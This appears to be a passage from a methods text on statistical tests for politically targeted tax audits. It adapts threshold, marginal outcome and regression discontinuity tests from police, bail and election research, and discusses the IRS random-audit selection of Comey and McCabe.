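In 57 of the departments, officers searched Black drivers more often than white drivers, and those searches succeeded less often. In 42, the search rates and hit rates supported opposite conclusions about discrimination, so the robust outcome test would have been inconclusive. A researcher might therefore want the more elaborate threshold test, which gave lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers in nearly every department.

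### Why the tests disagree about Raleigh

Raleigh's police department was one of those with conflicting rates. Its officers searched 4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 2% of the white drivers. They found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. The outcome test indicates that the police searched white drivers too readily, but the threshold test gave a lower threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for white drivers (9%).

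In the fitted model, the share of drivers with a risk above 20% was four times as high among Black drivers as among white drivers. These high-risk drivers raised the hit rate for Black drivers even though officers also searched some Black drivers with a risk of only 6%. In the earlier example, an authority likewise applied a lower threshold to critics but had a higher hit rate among them.

Simoiu and colleagues say it is hard to know which test is right about Raleigh, but they give three reasons for preferring the threshold test. First, officers searched Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers (3% against 2%) and found contraband less often (11% against 13%), and all the tests indicated a lower threshold for Hispanic drivers. This makes the outcome test's result for Black drivers an anomaly. Second, bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research on traffic stops. Third,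 stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search because an officer had seen suspected contraband. These searches succeeded 52% of the time, which could explain why more Black drivers had a high risk of carrying contraband.

The last reason is the most convincing because it uses information the model didn't have. The first shows only that the tests agree about a different group, and the second relies on the conclusion being familiar. A researcher who found an equally surprising result for critics would want evidence comparable to the contraband being in plain view, such as newspapers having already published many of the critics' accounts.

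### Checks on the North Carolina results

Simoiu and colleagues first ran a posterior predictive check, which compares the rates the fitted model predicts with the observed rates. The typical error was 0.1 percentage points for search rates and 2.9 points for hit rates. A good fit supports the model less strongly than a bad fit would have counted against it, because different thresholds can fit the same rates. For the blue drivers described earlier, a threshold of 35% fits the search rate and hit rate if their risks have a mean of 39% and a concentration of 26.5, but a threshold of 25% fits just as well if the mean is 34% and the concentration is 6.2.

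Simoiu and colleagues also checked how the model performs when officers don't apply one fixed threshold. They simulated stops from the fitted model, but let the threshold vary randomly from stop to stop with a standard deviation of up to 5 points. The estimates stayed fairly stable, and the gap between groups persisted. A standard deviation of 5 points is large, since lowering the threshold for Black drivers by that much everywhere would more than triple their search rate. But the simulated risks followed beta distributions, so the simulation doesn't test how the model performs when real risks follow a different distribution. It also gave every group the same amount of noise, whereas an audit office might judge critics less consistently than others.

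Thresholds may also vary for legitimate reasons. If officers searched more readily at night and stopped more Black drivers then, the estimates could falsely indicate a racial double standard. Simoiu and colleagues ran the test separately by year, time of day, and the driver's age and gender. The thresholds changed, but in every subset they were lower for Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers.

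Some searches legally require less suspicion, such as those of people on probation, and police routinely search many people after an arrest. When Simoiu and colleagues counted only searches that officers had justified by probable cause, and left out those that seemed connected with probation, the estimated thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The gaps kept the same direction, but the Hispanic threshold more than tripled while the Black threshold barely changed. It seems wise to trust the estimate of which group has the lower threshold more than the estimate of its exact level. For audits, the equivalent precaution is to leave out those the office had to open under a fixed rule.

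In placebo tests, Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week, and then with the season. Police have little reason to change their standards between Tuesdays and Thursdays, so a good test should find similar thresholds, and theirs did. A researcher studying audits could compare taxpayers with odd and even reference numbers. A test that fails this check is unreliable. Passing is weaker evidence of reliability, because the two placebo groups have almost the same risk distribution, whereas critics and non-critics may not.

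The records didn't show which offence an officer suspected. If officers were willing to search for cocaine on weaker evidence than for marijuana, and more often suspected Black drivers of carrying cocaine, the thresholds would differ by race for that reason. The same problem arises in tax audits if the tax office accepts a lower chance of finding fraud when the suspected fraud is very large, and critics are richer than other taxpayers.

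### A faster version

Each run of the original test can take hours, and a proper set of checks needs dozens of runs. In *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) replaced the beta distribution with one that is easier to compute. They used both versions to test police decisions to frisk people for weapons in 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City. The new version took 42 seconds to fit, compared with 5,977 seconds for the original.

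The new form, which they call a discriminant distribution, also has a natural interpretation for audits. Suppose a share φ of a group has broken the rules. The authority sees a signal x that summarises everything it knows about a taxpayer. Signals from people who have complied follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Those from violators follow a normal distribution with mean δ and the same standard deviation. By Bayes' rule, the risk of a taxpayer with signal x is

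R = 1 / [1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) × exp(−δx + δ²/2)]

Risk rises steadily with the signal, so a threshold for risk corresponds to a cut-off c for the signal. Write N(c) for the share of compliant taxpayers with signals above c, and V(c) for the share of violators above it. Then

audit rate = (1 − φ) × N(c) + φ × V(c)

hit rate = φ × V(c) / audit rate

The number δ measures how well the authority can tell violators from compliant taxpayers. A randomly chosen violator looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen compliant taxpayer 76% of the time if δ is 1, and 92% of the time if δ is 2. If the fitted δ is lower for critics than for non-critics, critics are harder to judge under the model, and a researcher can ask people who know the audit office whether that is plausible.

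The two versions' frisk thresholds had a correlation of 0.95, and both versions produced lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic pedestrians. Pierson and colleagues treat this agreement as a robustness check, since the versions assume different distributions. The check is fairly weak, because discriminant distributions can closely approximate many beta distributions. The new version's speed probably matters more in practice. Pierson and colleagues ran the test nearly 100 times for their paper. This took less than a day with the new version and would have taken about two months of continuous computing with the old one.

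They also extended the test to the decision to stop someone, for which there is no record of the people police did not stop. They assumed that officers were equally likely to encounter anyone living in a precinct, and took the population's racial make-up from the census. The estimated thresholds were about 6% for white, 1% for Black and 2% for Hispanic pedestrians. Halving or doubling the white share of each precinct's population changed each threshold by no more than about half a percentage point. Researchers unsure how many critics belong in the audit pool, as with the Canadian charities, could vary that number in the same way.

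### Offices, groups and the number of unknowns

To apply the test to audits, a researcher replaces police departments with regional offices, stops with members of the audit pool, and searches with audits. The offices must decide for themselves whom to audit, because the method relies on differences between offices.

The restriction on risk distributions needs more scrutiny for critics than for racial groups. It requires the ratio of critics' odds of a violation to non-critics' odds to be the same at every office. But critics in the capital might be newspapers and campaign groups with professional accountants, while critics in a farming region might be landowners in a dispute over land reform, so the ratio may differ between the two places.

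A more basic problem is the number of unknowns. The risk distributions require 2(D + G − 1) parameters, and there are GD thresholds. The records supply two rates for each group at each office, or 2GD in all. The data can determine the unknowns only if

2(D + G − 1) + GD ≤ 2GD

This is a minimum requirement, like needing at least as many equations as unknowns in algebra.

| Groups | Offices | Unknowns | Observed rates |
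|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 22 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 402 | 400 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 5 | 29 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 54 | 60 |
| 4 | 100 | 606 | 800 |

The last row is the North Carolina study. The most obvious design for political audits compares critics with everyone else. With D offices, this design has 4D + 2 unknowns but only 4D rates. Adding offices doesn't remove the shortfall of two, because each one adds four rates and four unknowns (two for its risk distributions and two for its thresholds).

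The software will still produce thresholds and credible intervals for two groups, and the output may look normal even though the priors determine whatever the data can't. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, without their restrictions, the model would be "identified by the priors rather than by the data". Their main results didn't change when they used broader priors, but they had four groups and 100 departments. Anyone comparing only two groups should repeat the analysis with several substantially different priors and report how much the thresholds change.

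With three groups of taxpayers, each extra office adds six rates but only five unknowns, so the rates outnumber the unknowns once there are at least five offices. The researcher could divide taxpayers into the government's public allies, its critics and everyone else, and then also test whether the authority is hard on critics, lenient towards allies, or both. The coders would have to identify allies as carefully as critics, and the authority must have audited enough allies to give a usable hit rate.

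Having enough rates doesn't guarantee precise estimates. If five offices have similar audit rates and hit rates, they provide little more information than one office. Splitting the non-critics at random to create a third group wouldn't help either, because the two halves would have the same rates apart from chance. Pierson and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested decisions to stop people. They couldn't run the usual placebo tests because groups such as those defined by month were too similar for the model to work.

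### How much the assumed distribution matters

Gaebler and Goel criticise the threshold test as "sensitive to the exact model form" and say that the data alone do not identify its estimates. This is partly self-criticism, since Sharad Goel also co-developed the original test and the faster version. They say their robust test requires much weaker assumptions.

The invented records show how large the effect can be. They come from a single office that audited 4% of non-critics with a 50% hit rate and 12% of critics with a 30% hit rate. Beta distributions of two quite different shapes fit these figures:

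| Shape of the risk distribution | Non-critics' threshold | Critics' threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tail off gradually | 42% | 22% |
| Most risks are almost zero, but a few are spread widely | 20% | 4% |

In the first row, 14% of non-critics and 10% of critics have broken the rules. In the second, the figures are 2.5% and 3.7%, and roughly four in five people have a risk below one in a thousand. Critics face a much lower threshold whichever row is right, as long as both groups have the same kind of distribution.

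The same row need not describe both groups. If most non-critics are wage earners with almost no opportunity to evade tax, the second row may describe them well. If most critics run businesses or campaign groups, the first row may suit them better. The thresholds would then be 20% for non-critics and 22% for critics, so there would be no double standard against critics. The normal priors that Simoiu and colleagues use for the group terms easily allow all of these distributions. Evidence from outside the audit records could help to decide between them, since they imply very different violation rates among non-critics, 14% or 2.5%.

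Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found signs of the same weakness in real data from police stops made around dusk in New York. Darkness makes it harder for officers to see a person's race, but it shouldn't suddenly change how many people in each group carry contraband. When Yuan and Ye ran the standard test separately on stops in daylight and in darkness, it produced sharply different risk distributions for the same groups. If the estimated distributions are unreliable, the thresholds estimated along with them may be too.

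Yuan and Ye propose a version of the threshold test that gives each group a single risk distribution for daylight and darkness, and requires the group's threshold to be no higher in darkness than in daylight. In simulations they built to satisfy its assumptions, this version detected more of the precincts with a double standard, but the standard test estimated the true thresholds more accurately. They attribute that accuracy to overfitting, which isn't persuasive when the true thresholds are known. Requiring a group's risk distribution to stay the same over a short period seems a sensible addition for audits too, for instance when a new minister changes an office's instructions. As Yuan and Ye acknowledge, the researcher still has to choose a form for the distribution and may choose wrongly.

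### If one central office orders the audits

Governments that want to target their critics may make the decision centrally. Suppose a unit at headquarters chooses which critics to audit, while regional offices choose among everyone else. The records may still list the critics' audits by region, but those audits no longer reflect separate local decisions. The standard model would treat one unit's policy as evidence from many offices, and its credible intervals could be much too narrow.

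If headquarters selects all the audits from one national list, D is 1. Each group then has three unknowns and only two rates, as in the invented records, so adding more groups doesn't help.

When only the critics' audits are centralised, the researcher could give the model one national threshold for critics and a separate threshold for non-critics in each region. That leaves 3D + 3 unknowns and 4D rates, which meets the minimum requirement if there are at least three regions and their rates differ. But it assumes that headquarters applies a consistent threshold, when it may be working from a list of names. It also assumes that the critics' risks vary between regions in parallel with everyone else's. This is doubtful if headquarters uses intelligence files that the regional offices never see, because the spread of a group's risks depends on what the people selecting the audits know.

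Shea (2023), in *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches*, tests one police officer at a time and doesn't assume a beta or any other specific distribution. The method looks for every set of search preferences that fits an officer's records, rather than a single exact estimate. If none of them treats white and minority drivers alike, Shea concludes that the officer is biased. The officer's threshold can vary randomly from stop to stop, so the bias can be stronger at some levels of risk than at others, or change direction.

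Narrowing down the possibilities requires something that changes the mix of drivers without changing the officer's preferences, such as the time of the stop, if different kinds of driver are on the road at different hours. Shea applied the test to the 50 officers in Nashville with the most searches and found six biased at the 5% significance level. At that level, two or three of 50 unbiased officers could fail by chance.

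A central audit unit could be tested like a single officer. The mix of cases that reaches it might change with the filing deadlines for different types of organisation. The researcher would have to be confident that the unit's attitude to critics didn't change at the same time, which rules out comparing the months before an election with quieter ones. The method also needs a lot of data. The Nashville officers had made more than 250 searches of each group on average, and few audit units will have investigated that many critics.

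## Using random audits, auditor assignment and close elections

The threshold test has to assume a shape for each group's risk distribution because audit records leave out everyone the authority didn't audit. Some tax offices choose a few of their audits at random, some assign each new file to the next auditor on the rota, and a few votes decide some elections. Researchers can use any of these sources of chance variation to make comparisons that need fewer assumptions about risk, but the necessary data are often hard to get.

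### What a lottery reveals

In a random audit, suspicion plays no part in the choice of taxpayer. If random audits of critics find violations 10% of the time, about 10% of all critics have broken the rules, give or take sampling error and whatever the auditors miss. In the notation used earlier,

hit rate of random audits = average of R over the whole group

The hit rate of ordinary audits is the average of R over only the members with R ≥ t. The hit rate of random audits is the average over all members, so it doesn't depend on t and can't show whether the authority holds critics to a different standard. A low hit rate among randomly audited critics means only that most critics obey the rules.

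The IRS runs its lottery, the National Research Program, to measure how well taxpayers comply. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which had earlier reviewed the Tea Party files, described how the programme worked for tax years 2017 and 2019 in *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022). IRS staff divided individual returns into 88 strata by features such as income and business earnings, and set a chance of selection for each stratum. For 2017 the chance ranged from 1 in 58,692 to 1 in 138, with higher chances at higher incomes. Each week a computer program sorted the new returns by taxpayer number and gave each one a number between 0 and 1 from a long random list. It selected a return if that number was no higher than the stratum's chance of selection, which was about 0.0072 in the stratum with the highest chance.

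Researchers have to correct for these unequal chances. The 337 returns that the IRS planned to draw from the most heavily sampled stratum represented 46,630 taxpayers, while the 1,118 from the least sampled represented 65.6 million. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second had broken the rules, an unweighted average of the audits would give a violation rate of 17%, although the true rate for the two strata together would be barely above 10%. If critics are richer than other people, using an unweighted average would exaggerate their violation rate more than other people's.

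Knowing a group's true violation rate helps with the tests in the last two sections. The invented records were consistent with either 14% or 2.5% of non-critics having broken the rules. In 400 random audits of non-critics, we would expect 56 violations in the first case and 10 in the second, so we could tell which rate was right. The random audits would also supply the third rate that the threshold test lacks when a single office chooses all the audits, although the researcher would still have to assume a beta distribution or something like it.

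Finding enough critics through random audits is difficult. If 1 taxpayer in 100 is a critic, 4,000 random audits will include about 40 critics. Four violations among those 40 would give a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 24%, which is too wide to distinguish between the critics' violation rates under the two accounts (10% and 3.7%). The authority could give critics a higher chance of selection, as the IRS does for people with high incomes, but then it would be auditing people more often because they oppose the government. Pooling random audits from several years is slower but less objectionable.

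### James Comey and Andrew McCabe

In July 2022, The New York Times reported that the IRS had selected two of Donald Trump's best-known adversaries, James Comey and Andrew McCabe, for these audits. Trump had dismissed Comey as FBI director in 2017. McCabe, Comey's deputy, became acting director and later lost that job too. Comey learned in 2019 that the IRS was auditing his 2017 return, and McCabe learned in 2021, after Trump had left office, that it was auditing his 2019 return. The IRS told both men by letter that it had to examine "randomly-selected tax returns", according to The Hill's *Comey, McCabe faced rare, intensive tax audits by IRS under Trump appointee*. Neither man knew of the other's audit until a Times reporter told him, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Trump enemies tax audits under review*.

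The Times put the odds of being selected for one of these audits at about 1 in 30,600, and the odds of the IRS choosing both men at 1 in 82 million, a figure that Tax Notes (2022) repeated. In Harvard Law School's *The odds are long but not impossible*, Keith Fogg, a former IRS lawyer, also thought the chances were slim. Robert Kerr, who had worked in the agency's research office, told Tax Notes that the selection of both men looked odd but was far from evidence of "funny business".

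The 1 in 30,600 is an average over all taxpayers, and the TIGTA figures show how much the odds varied by type of return. The table gives the chances of entering the original samples for the three strata whose rates TIGTA published. The last column gives the chance that the lottery would pick at least two people from a list of 200 prominent opponents over the two tax years.

| Chance of selection in the stratum | 2017 | 2019 | Two named people, one in each year | At least two of 200 opponents |
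|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 in 58,692 | 1 in 65,005 | 1 in 3.8 billion | 1 in 48,000 |
| Medium | 1 in 4,828 | 1 in 4,410 | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 280 |
| Highest | 1 in 138 | 1 in 202 | 1 in 28,000 | 70% |

The last column is a fairer measure of surprise, because the Times would also have had a story if the lottery had picked two other opponents. Still, Trump attacked few people as prominently as Comey and McCabe, and the chances would be far smaller with a list of 20 names. The strata of the two returns are also not public. The coincidence was a good reason to inspect the lottery, but no calculation of this kind could show that someone had rigged it.

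The IRS commissioner, Charles Rettig, and members of Congress asked TIGTA to investigate, and its staff concluded that the IRS had drawn the original samples at random. A contractor who had not worked on those samples reran the old programs with the original seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. A program given the same seed always produces the same list, and the rerun selected the same returns as the original run. The contractor also read the main selection program line by line and found no taxpayer numbers hidden in it. Rettig, a Trump appointee, told TIGTA that he had never directed anyone to add a taxpayer to the samples or remove one.

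An official who wanted Comey audited also could not simply have chosen a seed that would select him. The research office gave its contractor each year's seed before the filing season began, and a return's random number depended on its place in that week's file. That place depended on who else filed that week, which nobody could have known in advance.

The replication covered returns only up to April 2018 and July 2020, although the IRS kept drawing samples until the following spring in each case. The agency had not kept the original list of random numbers. The contractor also found that a programming error dating from 2010 had made the program reuse parts of the list, so it had not always selected the returns that the sampling plan called for. None of this suggests that anyone targeted particular taxpayers.

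A more serious problem arose later, when the IRS found that it didn't have the staff to audit all the returns it had selected, 11,581 for 2017 and 10,954 for 2019. It cut each sample to 4,000 by a further draw, but this time nobody documented the seeds beforehand. TIGTA warned that the seeds could have been chosen to ensure that specific taxpayers stayed in the sample. An official could try seeds until one gave the desired result. If the cuts fell evenly across the strata, a random seed would keep a given return about a third of the time, so this would take only a few attempts.

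But such an official could keep only people the original lottery had already picked. Rigging the later draws would have roughly tripled a person's chance of an audit in each year and raised the chance of auditing both men about eightfold, so most of the coincidence would remain. Comey's audit may not have depended on the later draws, because the IRS sent out the 2017 returns before it cut the sample and went on auditing 862 taxpayers whom the final draw had excluded. For 2019, it finished the cut before giving auditors any returns.

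TIGTA found no misconduct and made no recommendations, but said it was taking further steps to assess how officials had picked the later seeds. It does not appear to have published the outcome. The research office conceded that it could choose seeds "in a more public fashion", for instance in front of outside witnesses. The headline of Federal Times' *Tax audits of Comey, McCabe were random, inspector general says* (2022) gives the main finding, while The Hill's *Treasury watchdog finds no Trump retribution evidence in Comey, McCabe audits* notes that the report did not completely exonerate the agency. The Federal Times headline is right about the original draw, for which the evidence is strong. The evidence for the second draw is much weaker, since re-running a program with a given seed can't show why someone chose that seed.

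The Hill also reports that Richard Neal, a senior Democratic congressman, had asked the IRS whether it had selected either man for any other audit or compliance check between 2017 and 2022. Even if the lottery was fair, the IRS could have separately selected either man for one of these other checks.

### How to test a lottery

Comey's selection for audit was fair if everyone in his stratum had the same chance of being selected. The audit's outcome could not have helped the inspector general determine this, because the audit could have found a large unpaid bill or nothing at all whether or not the selection was rigged.

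The benchmark test is much more useful for random audits than for ordinary ones. Critics may deserve more audits than other people when the authority selects on suspicion, but a lottery should ignore their risk. Suppose 1,000 critics each have a 1 in 200 chance of selection. We would expect five random audits among them, and the probability of 12 or more is about half a percent. If the authority had audited 12, someone should check the code that selects taxpayers. The researcher must do the calculation within strata, because the design deliberately gives rich taxpayers a different chance of selection. The researcher must also write down the list of critics before learning who was selected.

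An office can run an honest lottery and then excuse the government's friends from their audits, perhaps by citing a staff shortage. Researchers can detect this by comparing the share of selected critics who were actually audited with the share of selected non-critics who were.

### Strict and lenient auditors

Chance can also help with ordinary audits if it determines which auditor decides whether to audit a file. Suppose an office gives its files in rotation to two auditors, one of whom opens twice as many audits as the other. The rotation gives both similar files, so any difference between the auditors comes from their standards. The following figures are invented.

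| | Files received | Audits | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics, lenient auditor | 500 | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Critics, strict auditor | 500 | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Non-critics, lenient auditor | 500 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Non-critics, strict auditor | 500 | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The strict auditor opened 50 more audits of critics than the lenient one and had 10 more hits. If both auditors would have audited the 50 most suspicious critics, the extra 50 audits succeeded 20% of the time. The extra 50 audits of non-critics succeeded 40% of the time. In general,

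marginal hit rate = (difference in hits per file) / (difference in audits per file)

These extra audits are cases the two auditors disagree on, so they lie much closer to the threshold than the average audit. The overall hit rates, 40% for critics and 53% for non-critics, understate the gap between the two groups. The robust outcome test would be inconclusive here because the office audited 15% of each group. With many auditors of gradually increasing strictness, a researcher could narrow the range of risk that the extra cases cover.

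Economists call this a marginal outcome test. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang developed it in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018), using bail hearings in Miami and Philadelphia, where defendants came before stricter or more lenient judges more or less by chance. Release, like a loan, is something people want, so bias against a group should make its outcomes better. They found that among defendants whom judges only just released, Black defendants were less likely than white defendants to commit another offence before trial. They concluded that the judges, particularly inexperienced and part-time ones, were biased against Black defendants. They also found some evidence that this was because judges overestimated the danger of releasing Black defendants.

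Domínguez, Grau and Vergara (2022) explain in *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* that a difference in overall offending between the groups doesn't distort this comparison, because only the borderline cases count. The test therefore avoids infra-marginality without needing a formula for the risk distribution.

To measure strictness, *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (2017) compares each judge with others in the same region for the same type of crime, and leaves out the defendant's own case so that it can't influence the measure. For audits, the researcher would compare auditors in the same office who handle the same kind of file. That requires the auditor's identity and a record of every file the auditor declined, which many offices don't keep. It also requires that files actually be assigned by rotation. If managers give the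 hardest files to their best auditors, an auditor may seem strict only because they received more suspicious files.

The sample also has to be large. In the table, the gap between the two marginal hit rates is 20 points, with a standard error of about 18 points, even though the auditors considered 1,000 files from each group. The office would need more than three times as many files for the 95% interval to exclude zero.

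Another assumption is that the strict auditor would open every audit that the lenient one would. Suppose instead that the strict auditor skips 20 of the 50 critics the lenient one would audit, including 10 who have broken the rules, and audits 70 others, with 20 hits. The totals are still 100 audits and 35 hits, so the formula still gives 20%, but 20 of the 70 audits that only the strict auditor would open, or 29%, are hits. This could easily happen if one auditor distrusts cash businesses and the other distrusts foreign transfers.

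Audits also have a weakness that bail does not, because the auditor who opens an audit often decides whether there was a violation, whereas judges don't decide whether a released defendant commits a crime. If the strict auditor reads the books more harshly and finds five more violations among the 50 critics whom both would have audited, the marginal hit rate rises from 20% to 30%, which removes half the evidence of a double standard.

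Used alone, the marginal test has a more serious limitation for political audits, because it misses targeting that a minister or headquarters imposes equally on every auditor. Suppose headquarters orders each of the two auditors to audit 20 more critics, all blameless, and these audits find nothing. The differences between the auditors stay the same, so the marginal hit rate is still 20%, while the critics' overall hit rate falls from 40% to 32%.

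### When one auditor has several thresholds

Canay and colleagues object that a marginal outcome test can show a gap between groups even when the auditor applies the same rules to both. Suppose an auditor opens any taxpayer's simple files once the risk reaches 20% and complicated files once it reaches 40%. Simple files are equally common among critics and non-critics. But critics have many files with a risk around 20% and few around 40%, so simple files make up 80% of their borderline cases, compared with 50% for non-critics. The marginal hit rate is then 24% for critics (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40%) and 30% for non-critics.

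This gap would still count as bias under Hull's definition, which is a departure from accurate prediction, because the auditor declined complicated files with a 39% risk but opened simple ones with a 20% risk.

In a political case, such a gap gives an investigator good reason to ask how the office treats complicated files. If the office can show that it follows the same rule when no critics are involved, the gap probably doesn't reflect political targeting.

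Better data would also reduce the problem. *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors* (Low and Pistaferri, 2025) points out that the objection applies when officials adjust their threshold in response to something the researcher can't observe, such as an applicant's appearance at an interview. A researcher who has the same paper file as the official can see that it is complicated and compare it with other complicated files.

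Ayres once argued that bail decisions avoid infra-marginality because a judge makes a continuous choice, the amount of money, as well as deciding yes or no. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021) objects that the judge first decides whether to demand cash at all, and the problem already arises at that step. The same objection applies to audits, because an authority chooses how much time to spend on a taxpayer only after deciding to open an audit.

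### Auditors who support the government and auditors who don't

Anwar and Fang (2006), in *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches*, compared police officers of different races. Officers of one race may search more readily than others without being prejudiced, for example because they mind searching less, but then they should search more drivers of every race. A general difference in willingness can't explain why one set of officers would search more white drivers than another set does, but fewer Black drivers. In their Florida data, officers of different races behaved differently, but the test did not show that any were prejudiced relative to the others.

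For political audits, we can replace the officers' race with the auditors' politics, and the drivers' race with whether the taxpayer is a critic.

| Share of files audited | Critics | Non-critics |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: auditors who support the government | 12% | 5% |
| Case A: auditors who support the opposition | 8% | 7% |
| Case B: auditors who support the government | 12% | 7% |
| Case B: auditors who support the opposition | 8% | 5% |

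In case A, auditors who support the government are stricter than other auditors with critics but more lenient with everyone else, so the ranking reverses and politics must be affecting someone's decisions. In case B, they are stricter with both groups, so the ranking stays the same and the test detects no political influence. A researcher can also rank auditors by hit rate, since an auditor with a lower threshold for a group should audit more of its members and succeed less often. The test compares auditors within each group, so it works even if critics and non-critics have different risk distributions, provided that all the auditors receive similar files.

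We can't tell from Case A who is at fault, because the government's supporters may be pursuing critics or the opposition's supporters may be protecting them. There could also be a milder bias in Case B, too weak to reverse the ranking.

The test's biggest limitation is that it can't detect a bias that all the auditors share. If a minister's speech frightens the whole office into auditing more critics, the two figures for critics in case B might rise from 12% and 8% to 20% and 15% without changing the ranking. Under a government that demands loyalty from its officials, a shared bias may be the most likely kind. The researcher also needs to know how each auditor votes or donates, and collecting that information could endanger the auditors.

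### Predicting the borderline cases

Many offices don't rotate files among auditors. Grau and Vergara (2021), in *A Simple Test for Prejudice in Decision Processes*, proposed using predictions to find borderline cases instead. For audits, a researcher would first estimate each taxpayer's probability of being audited from the recorded facts. Someone audited despite an estimated probability of only 3% was probably a close call. The prediction-based outcome test compares the hit rates of these unlikely audits between groups. If the hit rate is 15% for critics and 35% for non-critics, critics seem to face a lower threshold.

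This design is the cheapest of these because it needs only ordinary case files. But an audit can look unlikely because the office knew something that is missing from the files. A taxpayer with spotless returns whose former bookkeeper has handed over the real accounts will have a low predicted chance of an audit but a nearly 100% chance of owing more tax. If well-known critics attract more informants than other people, audits of them that looked unlikely will often find unpaid tax, which could hide a double standard. Leaving out audits that began with a tip would help, if the office recorded the tips honestly.

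### An independent measure of the truth

In every design that uses hit rates, the researcher learns the truth only about people the authority chose. Low and Pistaferri argue that this is a serious handicap, and illustrate it with American disability benefits. Officials reject some applicants who can't work and accept others who can. If officials demand stronger evidence from women, they will wrongly reject more women and wrongly accept fewer. The rejected women will then include more who can't work but also more who can, so the share who can't work may rise or fall. Low and Pistaferri conclude that an outcome test can miss the discrimination even when disability is equally common among men and women.

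This can't happen in the simplest version of the standard model, where officials estimate risk accurately and risk has the same distribution in both groups. In that case, a lower threshold always adds audits with lower risk than the rest, which lowers the hit rate. But officials' estimates may be poor, and equal violation rates don't guarantee equal risk distributions, as the example of the red and blue drivers showed.

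They get evidence of the truth from outside the authority, using a survey in which people say whether a health condition limits their work. They combine these answers with what the officials knew about each applicant to predict the chance that the applicant really had a limitation, then compare the rejection rates of men and women with the same predicted chance. A difference in these rates suggests that the officials applied different thresholds to men and women. They call this a conditional benchmark test and report strong evidence of taste-based discrimination against women.

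Random audits could serve the same purpose as the survey. A researcher would use them to predict violations from the information in tax files, then compare how often the authority ordinarily audits critics and non-critics with the same predicted risk. If it audits 60% of the critics with a predicted risk of 20–30%, but only 25% of the non-critics, it is treating similar files very differently. Unlike the outcome test, this comparison includes people the authority did not audit. Black and colleagues have already used random IRS audits to study who should be audited, as have Elzayn and colleagues in their work on racial disparities.

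The method still depends on knowing what the officials knew, so an unrecorded tip can bias its results too. The measure of truth must also be genuinely independent. Survey answers about disability, for example, may reflect how willing men and women are to describe themselves as disabled. Random audits select taxpayers by lottery, but tax office employees still carry them out.

### Narrow wins and narrow losses

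Researchers can use close elections to test whether losing political power causes people to face more audits, even without information about risk. A town where the governing party won 50.2% of the vote is probably much like one where it won 49.8%, since bad weather could have swapped the results. If audits are clearly more common in towns where the party narrowly lost, politics is a plausible cause.

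The technical name is a regression discontinuity design. The researcher plots the audit rate against the margin of victory, fits a separate line to the close races on each side of zero, and measures the jump where the lines meet the cutoff:

effect of losing = audit rate just below the cutoff − audit rate just above it

The key assumption is that everything else would change smoothly across the cutoff. This fails if, for example, a governing party falsifies close counts where it has the most to protect. Researchers can check for suspiciously few narrow defeats and for differences in audit rates that existed before the election. The standard method also requires each unit to be exposed to a single cutoff, but a company with branches in ten towns is exposed to ten elections. *Regression Discontinuity Aggregation* (2025) extends the method to such cases.

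Chingwere, Nsabimana and Sen (2025), in *Political alignment and tax audits*, use close elections to study the intensity and outcomes of audits of South African firms. They compare firms in municipalities that the then-governing African National Congress (ANC) narrowly won in the 2014 provincial elections with firms in municipalities that it narrowly lost. The study is unusually close to the subject of political audits, but a jump at the cutoff would need careful interpretation. South Africa elects its provincial legislatures by proportional representation, so coming first in a municipality does not decide who holds office there, though officials might still treat a place the ANC lost as opposition territory. The comparison is also between places rather than between owners, and a firm in a municipality that the ANC narrowly lost may well belong to an ANC supporter.

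*Congressional Elections and Union Officer Prosecutions* (Downey 2023) has clearer stakes at the cutoff, because the winner of a race for the US Congress takes the seat. Labour unions often support a candidate in these races. Officers of unions whose candidate barely lost were 1.5 percentage points more likely to face prosecution than officers of unions whose candidate barely won, which is a large effect given the base rate of 3%. Differences in honesty between unions are unlikely to explain the gap, because narrow winners and narrow losers should have attracted similar unions.

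The jump alone can't show which side received unusual treatment. Prosecutors may have pursued the losers' allies, or the winners may have shielded their own allies while the losers' allies got the treatment everyone should get. Downey's evidence suggests that protection of allies explains at least part of the jump. A low hit rate among critics is ambiguous in the same way.

*Tipping the Scales?* (Nyhan and Rehavi 2018) cites earlier work by Downey suggesting that charges against union supporters affect election results. If charges filed before polling day caused some candidates to lose close races, the barely losing side would contain more unions already in legal trouble. To address this, a study could count only prosecutions that began after the election and check that earlier ones were equally common on both sides.

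Nyhan and Rehavi used the election date as the cutoff in a study of federal corruption cases from 1993 to 2008, comparing charges filed just before and just after elections. Opposition defendants were more likely than defendants from the president's party to be charged before the vote, when the publicity would hurt their party most. Prosecutors also seemed to prepare these cases faster, but they did not appear to bring weaker cases against the opposition. Comparing conviction rates could therefore have missed the effect of politics on when people were charged.

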